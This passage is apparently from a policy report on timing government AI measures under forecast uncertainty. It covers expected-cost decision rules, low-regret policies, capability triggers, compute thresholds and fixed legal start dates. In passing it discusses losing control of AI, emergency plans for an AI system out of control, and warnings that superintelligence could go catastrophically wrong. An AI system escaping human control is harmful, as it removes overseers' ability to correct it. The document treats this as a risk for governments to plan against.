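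A minister who knows only that the chance of losing control is 33% cannot tell which decisions would reduce it, and Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why officials underuse forecasts. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate several risks under specific scenarios for AI progress, which helps separate the danger of rapid progress from other dangers. These estimates, like those in METR's pilot survey, were conditional on what AI might do, but a minister also needs estimates conditional on what the government does.

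Sarma and colleagues say that planning based on forecasts rarely develops by itself and probably needs direction from senior officials. A minister could require every options paper on AI to include forecasts of what would happen with and without the proposed policy.

### A rule for starting now or waiting

Suppose a ministry can start a measure now or a year from now. Starting a year early costs C. If the ministry waits and the capability arrives during that year, being late costs L. If q is the chance of arrival in that year, the expected cost of waiting is q × L, so the ministry should start now if

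qL > C

This is the same comparison as for the 4-unit safeguard, applied to a single year's delay. In the table, C is 1 and there are two officials. The official with a late view gives the capability a 3% chance of arriving in the year, and the official with an early view gives it 20%.

| Cost of being late (L) | Expected cost of waiting, late view | Expected cost of waiting, early view | Who should start now? |
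|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 10 | Both |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2 | Only the official with the early view |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.6 | Neither |

These two views differ by about as much as the experts' forecasts do. A constant yearly chance of 20% implies a median arrival date about three years away, close to Hassabis's forecast. A constant yearly chance of 3% implies a median about 23 years away, close to the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

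The officials disagree about whether to start now only if the cost of being late is between 5 and about 33 times the cost of starting early. If the ratio is lower, both should wait, and if it is higher, both should start. They can therefore estimate both costs first and debate the date only if the ratio falls within that range.

L is the hardest number to estimate, and it is easy to exaggerate. It should be the loss that the measure would avert, not the total loss from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and the measure would lower its probability by one percentage point, L is 10. An official who used 1,000 instead would start the measure at any q above 0.1%. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precautionary spending by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe.

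Values also affect L. In the survey of national security specialists, 35% said society should accept less than a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for AI leadership, while 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more. Those two groups would choose different policies even if they agreed on when advanced AI would arrive.

### What a year's delay can buy

The rule assumes that the ministry can start now and stop later, paying only for the time in between. But some costs can't be recovered. A company that redesigns a product to comply with a law does not get its money back if legislators repeal the law. Stopping can also be hard to reverse, since a ministry that closes a training college may need years to rebuild it.

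When a cost is irreversible, waiting can be worthwhile if it brings useful information. Suppose a measure costs 10 and the ministry can recover none of it. Being without the measure when the capability arrives would cost 50. The ministry thinks it equally likely that:

- the capability is coming soon, with a 20% chance of arriving in the next year; or
- it is so far off that nobody will need the measure for decades.

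Committing now costs 10. If the ministry waits and learns by the end of the year which view is right, it has a 50% chance of paying nothing. Otherwise, it has a 20% chance of losing 50 and an 80% chance of paying 10 for the measure, an average cost of 18. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 9, slightly less than committing now. But if the ministry learns nothing during the year, it has a 10% chance of losing 50 and a 90% chance of buying the measure anyway, so the expected cost of waiting is 14.

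The example overstates the value of waiting, because a single year is unlikely to settle the question completely. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about dates probably won't go away until the events are upon us, when only blunt and ineffective responses will be left. His argument is probably too pessimistic for some questions. For example, AI companies could publish figures within a year that show how much AI is speeding up its own development. The argument is more convincing for economic effects, because slow adoption through 2028 would fit both fast and slow forecasts.

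A ministry can often avoid choosing between acting now and waiting by dividing a measure into stages. Help for displaced workers can wait for evidence in labour statistics, but Sarma and colleagues point out that setting up the systems to deliver that help takes years of legislative and administrative work. A government can therefore pass the law and build the payment system now, then decide later when to start paying.

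### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues divide policies into those that are useful across many scenarios and those that make sense only under certain assumptions about timing. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI, forums for international coordination and the tracking of trends are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if it arrives early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it arrives later.

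Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar distinction in his newsletter, *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025). He wrote that he expected powerful AI soon, probably before the current presidential term ends. Yet he had so far promoted only measures that would also help if it came late, such as independent testing, better economic monitoring, more electricity generation and stronger security at AI companies. He worried about backing policies he would regret if his timeline was wrong.

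Clark also wrote that the safe measures would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027, so he was asking whether to take the riskier ones more seriously. Without that context, his worry can look like an argument against regulation. Officials should remember that his employer would have to comply with many of those measures and so has an interest in how he answers.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to define a low-regret policy more exactly. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set five conditions. A policy should:

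- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks turn out to be unlikely
- not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies

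The third condition keeps C low, and the last condition guards against an irreversible mistake. The recommendations cover seven areas, including transparency, government expertise, technology for verifying agreements, and competition with China.

The best way to compete with China may depend more on when advanced AI arrives than the label "low-regret" suggests. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead to allow more time to manage risks. Export controls on chips are one way to do this, and they may work well if advanced AI arrives by 2028. But Ord points out that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response, and could have pulled ahead.

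The value of work that takes years to produce results also depends on when advanced AI arrives, though less than people often assume. Ord thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. On that estimate, a five-year project that would be worthless if AI arrived first still has about 80% of the expected value it would have without that risk. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that governments and others cannot always postpone such work without loss. For example, each year that a ministry delays a training programme for AI specialists would postpone its first graduates by a year.

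The table applies the distinction to policies that governments are considering or could consider.

| Policy | If advanced AI comes early | If it comes late | How much the date matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers and trend tracking | Officials have a better chance of noticing dangerous capabilities in time | Still useful for the AI of the day | Little |
| Emergency plans for an AI system out of control | Could limit the damage | Some wasted staff time | Little |
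| Five-year training programme for specialists | May finish too late | Pays off in full | Moderately |
| Power stations | Useful if they are ready | Other customers can use the electricity | Moderately |
| Data centres | Useful if they are ready | May stand idle while their chips age | A lot |
| Legal limits on automated AI research | May prevent a disaster | May sacrifice years of useful progress | A lot |

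Sarma and colleagues include investment in computing infrastructure among the policies that should continue regardless of when advanced AI arrives, because stopping and starting is expensive. That is reasonable for research and training, but less so for data centres, because their chips soon become outdated.

For policies that do depend on the date, officials should plan for more than the most likely period. Ord divides one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by American presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. On that forecast, a plan based on arrival in the next term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord also criticises ministers who treat uncertainty as permission to pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance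 of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

### Triggers

A government can postpone a policy that depends on when advanced AI arrives and agree in advance what would make it reconsider. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a late arrival.

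Both triggers need more exact definitions. METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a 50% chance of completing tasks about a working week long. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, AI will reach two-week tasks at about the end of December 2026. A government that required an 80% success rate would have to wait until roughly August to October 2027, because the tasks AI can complete at that rate are four to six times shorter. It would also have to specify the kind of project, since AI does much better on work that a program can check.

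The research trigger is even more sensitive to wording. Anthropic's figures would give zero, 26% or more than 90%, depending on whether "automated" means that AI does the work alone, leads it or takes some part in it. Experts also disagree about what a high figure would mean. CSET, a Georgetown University centre, held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025 and reports that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

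A government also has to decide who will do the measuring. Its own testers can test any model they have access to on software projects, but only the companies know how much of their research is done by AI. Fist and colleagues note that companies don't have to disclose most of this information. They want companies to publish it voluntarily and oppose a legal mandate. This conflicts with their own plan for slowing research, which relies on thresholds for automated research that a government would need this information to apply.

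Two bills in the US Congress would partly fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on certain internal models, including any shown to be able to materially speed up or automate AI research. This last criterion is close to a trigger, although "materially" would still need a definition.

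The trigger must also leave enough time to act. If a capability grows at a steady rate, a government can work backwards from the level it considers dangerous:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a government wants a law in force before AI can complete projects that take a person 2,000 hours, or one working year, and the length of projects AI can complete doubles every four months. If the law takes one year to prepare, the government should start when AI can complete projects of 2,000 ÷ 2³ = 250 hours, or about six working weeks. If the law takes two years, the government should start at 2,000 ÷ 2⁶, or about 31 hours, a level GPT-6 Astra has already passed. A government with a slow legislature must therefore either act on early, ambiguous signs or pass the law in advance, with a clause that delays its effect until AI reaches a specified level.

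Sarma and colleagues nevertheless advise against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They argue that people cannot specify thresholds well in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. This is a strong objection to a rule that, for example, shuts down research as soon as a score reaches 50%, but a much weaker one to a trigger that only starts a review.

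Even a review needs someone responsible for holding it. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount. These steps were reasonable, but officials had to improvise them. A government could instead require a named minister to publish a decision, with reasons, within 30 days of a trigger, even if the decision is to do nothing. It could also set a trigger for relaxing a measure, such as two years without progress on the chosen test. Otherwise, policies adopted in case advanced AI arrives early may outlast the evidence for them.

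### Laws as bets on timing

Some legislators have dealt with uncertain timing by setting dates, and others by setting thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties, such as testing it and reporting serious incidents. The threshold triggers these duties without anyone having to predict when such models would appear. Developers also know before training begins roughly how much computation they will use.

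The threshold rests on the assumption that computation is a good guide to danger, which becomes less reliable every year. By 2025 the largest known model had used about 50 times the threshold. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in one year can be matched two years later with about a ninth as many, which is below the threshold. A fixed number can cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, yet miss small new models as capable as those it originally covered. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, so it can correct for these changes if it keeps measuring them.

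Other rules start on fixed dates. The table shows the chance that AGI arrives before each one starts, counting from early December 2026 and using the decision rule's yearly chances of 3% and 20%.

| Rule | Start | Chance that AGI comes first, late view | Chance that AGI comes first, early view |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, on safety plans and incident reports | January 2027 | Under 1% | 2% |
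| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 3% | 20% |
| Illinois's AI audits | 2028 | At least 3% | At least 21% |
| EU duties for high-risk AI inside products | August 2028 | 5% | 31% |

These chances matter more for some of the laws than for others. The EU's high-risk duties cover AI in areas such as recruitment and credit, where existing systems can already treat people unfairly. Delaying these duties does more harm the more people such systems affect each month, whether or not AGI ever arrives. Whether the 16-month postponement for stand-alone systems is wise therefore depends on how fast businesses adopt ordinary AI and how much better the rules will work once technical standards exist.

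The American state laws are more closely connected to frontier AI. New York's reporting duties are a fairly low-regret measure, because incident reports are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives. Audits are more expensive and need trained auditors, so the case for starting them later is stronger. But Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 50% chance that companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. If he is right, Illinois's auditors may have little time to learn their job before the systems they examine change completely.

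State laws also carry a political risk because the federal government could override them. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), President Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI, and he prefers a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. Companies may therefore hesitate to spend money complying with state laws.

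### Objections to acting early

Acting on an early date can damage an official's credibility if nothing happens. Clark worried that if people dramatise a danger and it does not appear, they will seem to have cried wolf, and policymakers will pay less attention to later warnings. In his essay for Forethought, Ord expects something like this in 2027, because so many people took the AI 2027 scenario for a firm prediction. Even if the yearly chance of AGI is 20%, there is about a 50% chance that three years will pass without it.

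The decision rule can include this cost. If R is the cost of a false alarm, the government should start now only if

qL > C + (1 − q)R

With C = 1, L = 10 and q = 20%, an R above 1.25 reverses the decision. With L = 50, R would have to exceed 11.25. R also depends on how the government presents the measure. Hiring more testers needs no public prediction, so R is close to zero. If a minister has to give a public warning, stating a probability is safer than naming a year, because a 20% chance is not refuted if the event doesn't happen.

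Forecasts can also change the events they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then based its plans on it, and companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could similarly attract money and talent, and make governments more anxious to build it first. This is a reason for officials to be careful about announcing a date as a national goal. It is a weaker reason to keep forecasts secret, because AI companies publish their own early dates, and a government that stays silent leaves the public with only those.

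Some critics fear that early rules will protect the largest companies from competition. TVW reports that Yann LeCun has called "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. Fixed compliance costs do burden small firms more. A rule that costs every developer $2 million a year would take 40% of a company's revenue if it earns $5 million, but only 0.01% if it earns $20 billion. Legislators can exempt small developers, though one of them may eventually be able to build a dangerous model. Sarma and colleagues note that part of the loss from regulation will always be invisible, because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued.

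The most influential objection in Washington is that slowing down would help China. Sanger and Volz describe it as the deciding factor for the White House. It is a strong objection to a pause by one country, because a country that leads by seven months and stops alone for three loses almost half its lead. But the argument depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that superintelligence built with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". If he is right, the leading country would suffer along with everyone else.

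The objection does not apply to most low-regret measures, because testing models, reporting incidents and writing emergency plans need not slow anyone down. But in a joint slowdown, each side would need to be able to check that the other was complying. National security specialists surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology had less confidence in international coordination than in any other way of reducing catastrophic risk. Fist and colleagues therefore recommend developing verification technology now, so that a government that later wants an agreement with China does not have to invent it first.
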